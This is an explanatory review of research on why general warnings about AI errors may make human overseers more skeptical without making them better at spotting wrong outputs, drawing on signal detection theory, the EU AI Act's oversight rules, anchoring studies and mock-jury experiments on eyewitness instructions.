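# Why warnings about AI fallibility may fail to reduce human overreliance

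## The problem, and what a warning is meant to do

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI output that is wrong. The task of preventing it falls largely to overseers, people whose job includes accepting, correcting or rejecting an AI system's outputs. Examples include a doctor who reads scans with a diagnostic program, a judge who receives a computed risk score for a defendant, a police officer who gets a match from face recognition, and a programmer who reviews code that a language model wrote. Employers and lawmakers expect overseers to catch errors, and telling them that the AI can be wrong is a common and cheap way to help. Courts have long given jurors similar warnings about eyewitnesses, and psychologists have tested those warnings for over forty years, with mixed results.

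### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance, which is something a person does, from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone may distrust a system and still follow it to save time. The paper's examples of overreliance include programmers who accept suggested code with security holes in it, and lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, though they could have looked the cases up.

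It is harder to say how common such failures are. Ibrahim and colleagues sorted 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that the yearly number involving overreliance grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread. But the database includes only failures that someone noticed and reported, and the researchers concede that evidence about overreliance on language models in everyday use is still thin.

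The opposite error is underreliance, which means rejecting a correct output. A doctor who dismisses a correct alert, for example, may miss a tumour. Appropriate reliance means that the overseer accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds that the overseer must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this definition, someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying, even though they will make few mistakes.

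Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It is one of several causes of overreliance. An overseer may, for example, check an output carefully and make the same mistake as the machine. Psychologists knew of automation bias from aviation long before language models existed, and they mostly explain it as misplaced attention. Tiredness, heavy workloads, poorly designed screens and a lack of accountability for the outcome all contribute to it. A warning addresses only some of these causes. An overseer with two hundred cases to clear by the evening may know that the system makes mistakes and still not have time to find them.

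### Three kinds of warning

The simplest warning is a general one, such as a disclaimer under a chat window that the AI can make mistakes, with no indication of when they occur. A targeted warning specifies the kinds of cases in which the system tends to fail, such as scans from a certain type of machine.

An uncertainty display is a signal attached to a particular answer, such as a percentage, a coloured highlight over a doubtful passage, or a hedge in the answer's own wording ("I'm not sure, but..."). Unlike a disclaimer, it changes from answer to answer, so it can in principle direct the overseer to the outputs that need checking. This works only if the signal tracks real errors, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for language models than for older systems that predicted a single label.

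User training takes place before the work begins. It may be a lecture on automation bias, a description of how the system works, or practice on examples with planted errors. The overseer then has to remember the training and apply it to each case.

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measures of all three kinds. These are mostly proposals about what could help. They rest on the plausible reasoning that people who do not know that a system fails have no reason to check it, but this does not show that people who do know will check the right things.

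### Awareness as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice. The Act's article on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated as of 27 July 2026) requires the company that supplies a high-risk system (the provider) to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act uses the psychological term for this tendency, automation bias.

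Besides being aware of automation bias, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may exempt police, migration and border authorities. Unlike the clause on automation bias, which prescribes a state of mind, the two-person rule prescribes a procedure that an inspector can verify.

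In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find that clause weak. To their knowledge, it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but it requires awareness of the bias, not a reduction in it. They see a considerable risk that providers will read it as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the user manual would satisfy. They argue instead that awareness measures have to work, because Article 14 also requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system. This would be difficult to enforce, since one bad decision seldom proves bias and a court would probably have to rely on expert testimony about the conditions in which the overseer worked.

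Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the clause binds the provider, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls the workload and working environment that contribute to automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not mention automation bias. A provider anxious to comply might also encourage doubt about every output. Overseers would then reject many correct outputs, harming the deployer and the people whose cases are at stake.

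The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed the application of Article 14 of the Act, originally set for 2 August 2026, without changing the article's wording. The new date is 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as those by police and courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. As of December 2026, no provider is yet under the duty.

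Two other amendments are relevant to warnings. For AI in regulated products, the Commission may now limit specific requirements of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The amended Article 4, on "AI literacy", requires employers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, where it previously required them to ensure that this understanding was sufficient. Employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. European law therefore still relies on awareness, but the general duty to train people for it is weaker.

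### The precedent of mistaken eyewitnesses

Criminal courts faced a similar problem much earlier. A witness who picks the wrong man out of a police lineup is usually sincere, so jurors cannot catch the error by looking for signs of lying. The US National Registry of Exonerations collects cases since 1989 in which a convicted person was later cleared. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* (Helm and Chen, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the registry listed mistaken witness identification in 995 of 3,676 cases, or about 27 percent. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* (Wise, Sartori and colleagues, 2014) puts the share at about 75 percent in a narrower group, the 312 US cases in which DNA evidence cleared the convicted person. Neither figure is an error rate for witnesses in general, because both cover only cases in which the convicted person was later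 cleared. But they show that false identifications can survive all the ordinary checks of the criminal process.

Part of the reason is that people tend to believe witnesses. Helm and Chen cite a survey of 1,500 members of the US public in which 63 percent agreed that memory works like a video camera. None of the experts asked agreed. Helm and Chen also review experiments in which participants judged identifications whose accuracy the researchers knew. In one, by Lindsay and colleagues (2000), US students believed 73 percent of the true identifications and 49 percent of the false ones.

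The usual safeguards do little about this. Wise and colleagues explain that cross-examination helps only if the lawyer knows which circumstances make a witness unreliable, and the jurors understand why the answers matter and can apply that knowledge to the case. They found evidence against each of these conditions. Judges are not reliably better informed than jurors, and 160 US judges averaged 55 percent on a test of knowledge about eyewitnesses. Many scholars therefore recommended two other remedies. One is the cautionary instruction, in which a judge tells jurors to take care with a type of evidence, such as the well-known American *Telfaire* and *Henderson* instructions. The other is the expert witness, usually a psychologist, who explains to the jury how memory fails.

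These remedies resemble the ones now offered for AI. A typical cautionary instruction works like a general disclaimer, and expert testimony is closer to user training. Jurors and overseers are also in similar positions, because both must judge statements from a source that may be confident but mistaken, often without an independent way to check them. However, a juror typically hears a case once and may never learn whether the witness was right, whereas an overseer may see thousands of outputs from the same system and can sometimes look up the answer.

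Most of what psychologists know about courtroom warnings comes from mock jurors, research participants who give a verdict on a staged or written trial. Researchers cannot randomly assign warnings to real juries, and in a real trial nobody may know whether the witness was right. So they write different versions of a trial. In one, the witness saw the robber close up and in good light; in another, the robber wore a disguise and held a gun. The researchers randomly assign participants to a version, with or without the judge's warning, and compare verdicts across the groups.

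This design gives experimenters control but sacrifices some realism. A scripted witness has seen nothing and so can't be right or wrong, which means experimenters have to use good or poor witnessing conditions as a proxy for accuracy. Some, including Helm and Chen, avoid this problem by using identifications made by real people who watched a staged theft.

### Sensitivity and skepticism

Every decision about a fallible source, whether a witness or an AI system, has one of four results.

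| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Source is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Source is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

A warning ought to move decisions in the bottom row from left to right and leave those in the top row where they are. If it does, it has raised sensitivity, which is how well a person's decisions separate right outputs from wrong ones, or reliable testimony from unreliable. A warning may instead move decisions to the right in both rows by about the same amount. Psychologists call this a skepticism effect, because the person has become harder to convince but no better at telling the cases apart. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty, treats sensitivity and this general shift as separate quantities.

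The students who judged eyewitnesses accepted 73 percent of the true identifications and 49 percent of the false ones. Suppose one warning lowers both figures by 20 points, and another lowers only the second. The table below shows the results for equal numbers of true and false identifications. Only the first row is based on real data.

| | Accepts when source is right | Accepts when source is wrong | Accepts overall | Decides correctly |
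|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 73% | 49% | 61% | 62% |
| **Skepticism effect** | 53% | 29% | 41% | 62% |
| **Higher sensitivity** | 73% | 29% | 51% | 72% |

The warning that produces only skepticism lowers acceptance twice as much as the useful one but leaves the share of correct decisions unchanged. A researcher who measured only acceptance would therefore choose the wrong warning. A fall in overreliance does not by itself prove success either, since both warnings reduce it by 20 points. The researcher also needs to know whether people still accepted the correct outputs.

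The damage grows with the accuracy of the source. If the source is right nine times out of ten, as many AI systems are, the skepticism effect in this example cuts correct decisions from about 71 percent to about 55 percent, because nearly everything the person now rejects was right.

Studies of AI advice do not always measure what this comparison needs. Some record agreement with the AI, which also counts people who would have given the same answer without it. Others use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves from a first answer toward the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). This isolates the influence of the advice better, but neither measure shows whether the person should have moved. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what participants did. They kept 22 papers out of 729 search results, excluding several that had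 recorded only accuracy, agreement or switched answers.

A skepticism effect can be welcome. Someone who thinks convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one may want jurors to be harder to convince in general. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that EU lawmakers may likewise have preferred overseers who correct too much to overseers who correct too little. The case for such a preference depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and it is much weaker in a hospital, where wrongly dismissing an alert can be as harmful as wrongly accepting one.

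## Theory: why knowing that a source errs does not show which answers are wrong

How much extra caution is worthwhile depends on how often the source errs, how well people can spot its errors, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate the right amount from these three factors. *Signal Detection Theory*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists recognising a face, reading a medical test and deciding whether a defendant is guilty among the theory's uses. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI.

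### Sensitivity and criterion as numbers

In a simple model, a single score represents how convincing each output seems to the overseer. Right outputs score higher on average, but some wrong ones look excellent and some right ones look odd, so a graph of the scores shows two overlapping bell curves. The overseer accepts every output that scores above a cut-off, called the criterion, and rejects the rest.

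Two shares describe the outcome. H is the share of right outputs that the overseer accepts, and F is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts. The function z converts a share into standard-deviation units on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.98) is about 2. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves:

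d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Someone who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c, comes from the same two shares:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The overseer is lenient when c is negative and strict when it is positive. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to compute such measures. The simple versions used here assume that the two curves have the same width, which is only approximately true of real data.

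A general warning is the same for every output, so the overseer learns something about how many outputs are wrong but not which ones. This gives the overseer a reason to raise the cut-off, but it does not make wrong outputs look less convincing relative to right ones. The theory therefore predicts that c rises and d′ does not change.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, 90 of them right. The overseer accepts 95 percent of the right ones and 80 percent of the wrong ones. Since z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.80) is 0.84, d′ is about 0.80 and the criterion is about −1.24, which is lenient. A general warning then raises the criterion by 0.5 and changes nothing else. Both z values drop by 0.5, to 1.14 and 0.34, so the overseer now accepts 87 percent of the right outputs (H = 0.87) and 63 percent of the wrong ones (F = 0.63). The last row of the table shows what happens if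 the overseer instead gets better at spotting errors.

| | H | F | d′ | Right outputs rejected (of 90) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| **Stricter criterion** | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| **Higher sensitivity** | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The warning stops about 1.7 errors and causes about 6.9 needless rejections, so it is worthwhile only if accepting an error does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right output. If the AI is right 99 times out of 100, and H and F stay the same, the warning stops 0.17 errors and causes 7.5 needless rejections, and the threshold rises to about 45. Stopping a tenfold error in a drug dose may well justify 45 needless rejections, but stopping a clumsy sentence in a summary does not. The gain in sensitivity, by contrast, stops three errors and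 causes no needless rejections, so it is worthwhile at any ratio.

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, even the unwarned overseer does worse than someone who accepts all 100 outputs unread, making 12.5 mistakes instead of 10. Rejecting anything makes sense here only because some errors do more harm than a needless rejection. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), a mathematical model of people working with automated aids, includes the standard rule for the best criterion, which depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and the ratio of harms to benefits. By that rule, the unwarned overseer's criterion is already the best one if an accepted error is 3.3 times as harmful as a needless rejection, and the warned overseer's is the best one if it is about 5 times as harmful.

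These calculations assume that rejected outputs are discarded. In many jobs the overseer rechecks them instead, so a needless rejection wastes only the time of a check. If the recheck always finds the right answer, the warning adds 8.5 checks and prevents 1.7 errors, so it is worthwhile whenever preventing an error is worth more than the time of about five checks. At 99 percent accuracy the threshold is about 46 checks, which may still be worthwhile if a check takes ten seconds.

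Real rechecks are less reliable. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews to simulate a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. The second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of the disputes in which the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 percent of those in which it was wrong. At these rates, the break-even ratio in the example falls from about 4 to about 2.5, not counting the cost of the second person's time.

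### Where real overseers stand

In the same datasets, Berger and colleagues found that when AI advice contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted it in 34 percent of cases where it was right and resisted it in 80 percent of cases where it was wrong. Put into the formulas above, these pooled figures give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a criterion of roughly +0.6. So people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and they were strict about accepting it, although the AI was right in about six out of ten disagreements. The mismatch was worst for the hotel reviews, where the AI was 87 percent accurate and people on their own were 51 percent accurate. Taking more of the advice would have helped people there, but a general warning would have pushed them to take less.

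The figures cover only cases in which someone formed an opinion first and the AI then disagreed. They leave out errors that the person and the AI shared, and many overseers see the AI's output before they have an opinion. The figures therefore don't show that overseers in general trust AI too little.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that an AI recommendation can shift people's criterion without significantly changing their sensitivity. They gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had one of four kinds of help from a simulated assistant that was right 70 percent of the time. In all three groups that saw recommendations, people needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people working alone did. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between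 the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the shift. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. The criterion in this experiment concerns the puzzle, not trust in the AI, and recommendations are not warnings. Still, the result makes it plausible that a line of warning text on the screen could shift a criterion in the opposite direction, also without changing sensitivity.

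### What it takes to correct a bias

An overseer who accepts 80 percent of wrong outputs needs more than effort to correct this bias. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out the conditions for such a correction. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates them, saying that people must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their responses to adjust them.

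The 1996 paper tested this on anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls a later estimate toward it. In its largest experiment, 408 students who knew little about the subject estimated how many doctors the local phone book listed. Students who saw no number beforehand guessed 219 on average. The others first copied down a meaningless ID number and compared it with the number of doctors, and they guessed far higher. The researchers also warned seven groups of these students that numbers in people's heads can distort their answers, and asked them not to let this happen. The wording and timing of the warning varied, and one group received it only after answering. Every warned group still guessed significantly higher than the students who had seen no number, and no warned group differed significantly from the unwarned students who had seen one.

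The warnings did have some effect. Students who were correctly warned early on that large numbers push estimates up gave average estimates of roughly 490 to 540, while students who were falsely told that large numbers push estimates down averaged 641. Both groups adjusted their guesses to counter the bias they had been warned about, but they couldn't know how much to adjust. In a smaller experiment, Wilson and colleagues tried to motivate participants by offering a restaurant dinner for the most accurate answer, but the anchor affected estimates just as much.

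The students thought the number had influenced other people more than it had influenced them. The wording and timing of the warning changed how much influence they thought the number had on others, but not how much they thought it had on themselves. Students who reported no influence at all still guessed 365 on average.

A general warning about an AI system supplies little of what Wilson and Brekke require. It makes overseers aware that the system errs, but not that they have just believed an error. It implies that they should trust the system less, which is the wrong direction for people like those in Berger and colleagues' data, and it doesn't indicate how much less. Anchoring on an ID number has a simple cure in principle, because the number deserves no weight, but an AI output is usually right. In the worked example, 90 outputs need no correction and the other ten need complete correction,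 so no uniform discount can be right for both. Motivation and the ability to adjust have to come from the overseer's job, through accountability, time and some independent source of information.

Because several conditions can fail separately, the theory predicts mixed results, and studies have found them. Wilson and Brekke's survey of earlier forewarning studies, quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010), found that awareness sometimes removed a bias, sometimes led people to correct too little or too much, and sometimes did nothing. Overcorrection is also the worry about warnings in courtrooms and with AI. For example, when people realised that an arbitrary event had put the idea of kindness in their minds, they often rated a stranger as less kind than they normally would. Raees and Papangelis reviewed attempts of all kinds to improve reliance on AI and found similarly mixed results,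 with positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six.

Teaching people how to spot errors tends to work better than warning them that errors occur. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes an experiment on logical reasoning in which lessons helped only if they combined abstract principles with examples to practise on. A general warning about AI errors resembles a lesson that gives the principles without the examples.

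### Misleading cues, costly checks and fading attention

Once warned, an overseer has to look for signs of error, and the easiest to notice is how an answer sounds. This helps them tell right answers from wrong ones only if the two sound different. Witnesses sometimes sound more confident when they are right, but language models may not. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in their review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, that correct and invented answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. An overseer who responds to a warning by rejecting hesitant-sounding answers would then reject some correct ones and accept confident wrong ones.

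*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) offers some indirect evidence about tone. In its experiment, 199 people saw six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. For half of the people, the chatbot gave the same answers in a warmer style, with emojis and an opening "Amazing question!" These people agreed with wrong answers more often than those who used the neutral chatbot, which the paper presents as a route to overreliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance. This looks more like a greater readiness to accept any answer (a looser criterion) than a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (a loss of sensitivity). The experiment varied warmth, not confidence, so the case against confident wording rests here mainly on the argument that such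 wording carries no information.

Cues matter because checking everything is expensive. A person who weighs the effort will check an output if

p × q × L > t

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q the chance that a check would reveal this, L the loss from accepting an error, and t the cost of the check. Say that a check finds half of all errors. With a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time, checking pays if an error costs more than 20 checks. At 1 percent it has to cost more than 200. A general warning can raise a person's estimate of p, but it raises it for every output at once, so if the outputs look equally important, the sensible response is to check all of them or none. A targeted warning changes the sum. If half of the errors fall in one recognisable fifth of the outputs, p in that fifth is 25 percent, and checking there pays once an error costs more than 8 checks.

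Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study behaved much as if they had a single policy for all of the chatbot's answers. They had a web-search button next to the chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Their general trust in chatbots predicted whether they checked an answer, but whether the answer was wrong did not. This fits the explanation based on the effort of checking, but the study did not test that explanation because the researchers never varied how much effort a check took.

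Blanchard and colleagues judge that features that make checking easier, such as links to sources, reduce reliance on wrong answers more reliably than general warnings, whose effects they consider the weakest and most mixed. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received a recommendation took 29 seconds per puzzle on average, while those who had to explore the evidence without one took 49 seconds and were not significantly more accurate. An overseer who skips the extra effort may be careless, or may have noticed that it rarely improves accuracy.

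People generally respond less and less to a stimulus that recurs without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. A permanent disclaimer is likely to cause it because the same words appear under right and wrong outputs alike. An overseer who stops reading them loses no information about whether a particular output is wrong. For AI disclaimers, this is a prediction from general psychology. The experiments by Yazan and colleagues and by Benk and Miller do not test it, since they ran for only six questions and twenty puzzles, respectively, and neither varied a warning. In the six-question session, participants wrote to the chatbot less as they went on, but they visited websites about as often at the end as at the beginning, and the researchers attributed the change to fatigue.

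### How a warning could still raise sensitivity

Many people who write about decision-making nonetheless hold that awareness of a distortion in one's thinking is the best defence against it. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, a study of false beliefs that survive correction, quotes Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa to this effect. They concede that awareness may not remove the distortion, but argue that people who know about it can build tests into their decision-making that catch the errors.

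Signal detection theory allows for this, because a warning that only makes the overseer more skeptical at the first step can still make the whole procedure more sensitive. In the worked example with a perfect recheck, the warning raises the overseer's initial cut-off for accepting an output. The overseer then rechecks the doubted outputs and accepts only the right ones. The whole procedure accepts all the right outputs and 63 percent of the wrong ones. Without the recheck, the warned overseer would have rejected about 11 right outputs.

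It therefore matters whether a check reveals the error. A lawyer who looks up a case that a language model invented will discover that it doesn't exist. Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, chose topics on which online sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. In their experiment, people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, and some presumably found the same mistake there.

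That experiment also provides the best evidence here that knowledge can help. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, as we would expect if they differed in criterion. Those who rated themselves more familiar with AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, without doing significantly worse when it was right, which suggests a difference in sensitivity. This is a correlation, and gaining such familiarity probably takes longer than reading a disclaimer. Still, it is evidence against the view that telling people about AI can only change how much they trust it.

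Whether a warning leads to useful checks also depends on what its readers already believed. It can change the behaviour of someone who thought the system made no mistakes and has the time and means to look things up, but someone who already knew the system made mistakes learns nothing from it.

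## Mock-trial experiments on judges' warnings about eyewitnesses

Signal detection theory predicts that a general warning only makes people stricter. If so, a judge's warning about eyewitnesses should lower convictions whether the identification is good or bad. Psychologists have tested such warnings on mock jurors since the 1980s. In most of their experiments, the warnings either made jurors more skeptical of good and bad identifications alike or had no effect on verdicts. But many of the experiments had weak designs, and scholars disagree about how much this research proves.

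### How the experiments measure sensitivity

Researchers usually divide mock jurors into four groups. Two groups get strong identification evidence and two get weak evidence. In each pair, one group hears the judge's special instruction, and the other hears either a more ordinary instruction about eyewitnesses or none.

To measure sensitivity, researchers check whether the gap in convictions between strong and weak evidence is wider among jurors who heard the instruction than among those who didn't (a statistical interaction). An instruction that only makes jurors more skeptical leaves the gap about the same. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) explain in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* that such an instruction reduces wrongful convictions but also increases wrongful acquittals.

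In 1985 Richard Katzev and Scott Wishart showed a forty-minute burglary trial to 108 students, who formed thirty juries. Before deliberating, students who had heard the judge comment on eyewitness identification were more inclined to acquit. But all the students had seen the same identification, so the result does not show whether their caution was justified. The legal scholar Leverick, in *Jury Instructions on Eyewitness Identification Evidence*, found only five peer-reviewed studies of such instructions, including this one, and argued that all had serious flaws.

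### The Telfaire instruction

Most of the early experiments tested the model jury instruction from *United States of America v. Melvin Telfaire* (1972), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court thought the standard instruction on identification used there did little more than incorporate one sentence based on a 1942 ruling, so it included a longer one in its decision, which trial judges could adapt to each case. Another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, adopted the instruction in *United States of America v. Albert Junior Holley* (1974) and warned that it would view any failure to give something equivalent "with grave concern". Wise and colleagues describe the Telfaire instruction as the most widely used eyewitness instruction in the United States.

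In the *Telfaire* instruction, the judge asks jurors to consider whether the witness had an adequate opportunity to see the offender, including the time, distance and lighting and whether the witness already knew the person. The judge also asks them to consider whether the identification came from the witness's own memory and how long after the crime it took place, and reminds them that the prosecution must prove the offender's identity beyond reasonable doubt. According to Leverick, critics often say that the instruction lists relevant factors without explaining how they affect reliability, and that it seems to treat a confident witness as an accurate one. So although it names some of the circumstances that a targeted warning would cover, it gives jurors little help in judging a particular witness.

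Greene (1988), in *Judge's Instruction on Eyewitness Testimony*, tested the *Telfaire* instruction with a videotaped trial of a defendant accused of throwing a bottle in a bar and blinding another customer. In the strong version, a member of the bar staff had a clear view in good light. In the weak version, the bar was dim and something partly blocked her view. Student mock jurors had thirty minutes to deliberate. According to Papailiou and colleagues, the instruction cut convictions on the strong evidence from 41 percent to 7 percent, while convictions on the weak evidence stayed at 3 percent. The gap therefore shrank from 38 points to 4, which suggests that the instruction may have made jurors worse at telling strong evidence from weak.

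This is hard to interpret because only 3 percent of jurors convicted on the weak evidence without the instruction, which left almost no room for a drop. Suppose the instruction changed only the jurors' criterion, by enough to lower convictions on strong evidence from 41 percent to 7 percent. Under signal detection theory, convictions on weak evidence would then have fallen from 3 percent to about 0.1 percent, a difference of one juror in a group of 35. The result is therefore consistent with jurors becoming more skeptical but no less able to tell strong evidence from weak.

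But a lack of room cannot explain why convictions on the *strong* evidence fell by 34 points. Leverick argues that this evidence was not strong. Nobody saw the defendant throw the bottle, and even in the strong version the witness testified only that he "might have done so". Jurors who acquitted after a reminder about reasonable doubt were arguably right.

Greene then rewrote the instruction in simpler language and added findings about confidence, stress and the passage of time. She tested the new version on 139 people who had been called for jury service but not chosen for a trial. Leverick reports the proportions who voted to acquit.

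| | Acquit on strong evidence | Acquit on weak evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No instruction** | 22% | 42% | 20 points |
| **Telfaire instruction** | 35% | 41% | 6 points |
| **Rewritten instruction** | 75% | 73% | −2 points |

These people convicted far more readily than the students had, so verdicts had plenty of room to move in either direction. Those who heard the rewritten instruction also knew more than the others about what makes a witness unreliable. Yet they acquitted at almost the same high rate whether the witness had seen the bar clearly or not. This is stronger evidence of a skepticism effect than the first experiment provides, but the groups were small. Each had about 23 people, so the 20-point gap in the top row amounts to about five people. Leverick's complaint about the "strong" evidence also applies here, since the witness's testimony was just as tentative.

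Other researchers tested clearer contrasts between weak and strong identifications. In 1990 Brian Cutler, Hedy Dexter and Steven Penrod showed 144 students a robbery trial. In one version the robber wore a hat and brandished a handgun, and the witness identified the defendant fourteen days later. In the other the robber wore no disguise and kept the gun hidden, and the identification came after two days. The *Telfaire* instruction had no significant effect on verdicts. It did not make the students significantly more skeptical overall or more sensitive to the differences between the versions. In 1996 Gabriella Ramirez, Dennis Zemba and Edward Geiselman used a similar robbery trial and found that the instruction lowered convictions in both versions. In a second experiment, students remembered the researchers' rewritten instruction better than the original, but their verdicts were about the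 same. In this experiment too, the version with the stronger identification left much room for doubt, because the witness had seen the burglar for only twenty seconds and a friend gave the defendant an alibi.

Wise and colleagues report that Brian Bornstein and Joseph Hamm also tried giving mock jurors written copies of an instruction, changing the judge's demeanour and making the instruction interactive. None of these changes raised sensitivity. Leverick leaves this work out of her review because it did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal and gives few details of its methods.

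None of these experiments found a significant gain in sensitivity, and their results conflict on whether the *Telfaire* instruction makes jurors more skeptical. Several share the same defects, so together they provide less evidence than one would expect from so many experiments. They do show fairly consistently that clearer wording improves what jurors know or remember without improving their verdicts.

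### The Henderson instruction

New Jersey produced a more promising instruction. *The Intractability of Inaccurate Eyewitness Identification* (Rakoff and Loftus, 2018) describes the case that led to it. In 2003 a witness to a murder picked Larry Henderson out of a set of police photographs, and serious problems with the witness's confident account later emerged. In 2011 the state's Supreme Court used the case to set new rules. If a defendant has some evidence that suggestive influences affected an identification, the judge must hold a hearing on its reliability. If the judge then lets the jury hear the identification, the judge must also instruct the jury on the factors relevant to the case.

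The court published that instruction in July 2012. The judge tells jurors that memory does not work like a video recording and that errors can arise when a person perceives, retains or recalls an event. The judge then explains the effect of each relevant witnessing condition. For example, a visible weapon can draw attention away from a face, and a hat or sunglasses can make an identification less accurate. The judge also tells jurors that a lineup should include at least six people or photographs, that an officer who knows which one is the suspect may give this away, and that praise from the police can make a witness falsely confident. The judge adds that no single factor proves that a witness is mistaken.

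This is much closer to a targeted warning than the *Telfaire* instruction is, and its supporters expected a lot from it. Chief Justice Stuart Rabner said it would reduce the risk of wrongful convictions and help jurors reach informed decisions. Barry Scheck, a director of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, predicted the instructions would "revolutionize the way that juries scrutinize identification evidence".

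Papailiou and colleagues tested these hopes with 335 adults recruited online. Participants watched a trial of about 35 minutes with opening statements, three witnesses, closing arguments and a judge. The defendant was accused of robbing and murdering a cashier, and the case depended on one witness who had picked him from a set of photographs. Her testimony had two versions, which differed in ten details of how the police had questioned her and run the identification. In the strong version, for example, the officer did not know who the suspect was, told her that the culprit might not be among the photographs, and showed her eight of them. In the weak version, the officer knew who the suspect was, omitted this caution, showed her five photographs and afterwards confirmed her choice. At the end, the judge read either the *Henderson* instruction or a short one, modelled on Florida's, with general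 questions such as whether the witness seemed to have an accurate memory.

| | Convict on strong identification | Convict on weak identification | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard instruction** | 26% | 23% | 3 points |
| **Henderson instruction** | 12% | 9% | 3 points |

The *Henderson* instruction more than halved convictions. The odds of a guilty verdict were 2.55 times as high under the standard instruction (95% CI 1.37 to 4.89). But the gap in conviction rates between strong and weak identifications stayed at 3 percentage points, and the interaction test gave a p-value of 0.84, so there was no sign that the instruction had changed jurors' sensitivity to the strength of the identification. In signal detection terms, the criterion for convicting rose from about 0.7 to about 1.3, while sensitivity was close to zero under both instructions, between 0.1 and 0.2.

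The study could have failed to detect a moderate improvement in jurors' sensitivity. Each of the four groups had between 80 and 88 people, and a rough calculation from those numbers puts the margin of error on the change in the gap at about 16 points in either direction. The study is much better evidence that the instruction lowers convictions than that it has no effect on sensitivity.

Low conviction rates are less likely to have hidden an improvement here than among Greene's students. The instruction lowered convictions from 23 to 9 percent on the weak identification and from 26 to 12 percent on the strong one. If it had been perfectly selective, convictions on the strong identification could have stayed at 26 percent, leaving a gap of 17 points.

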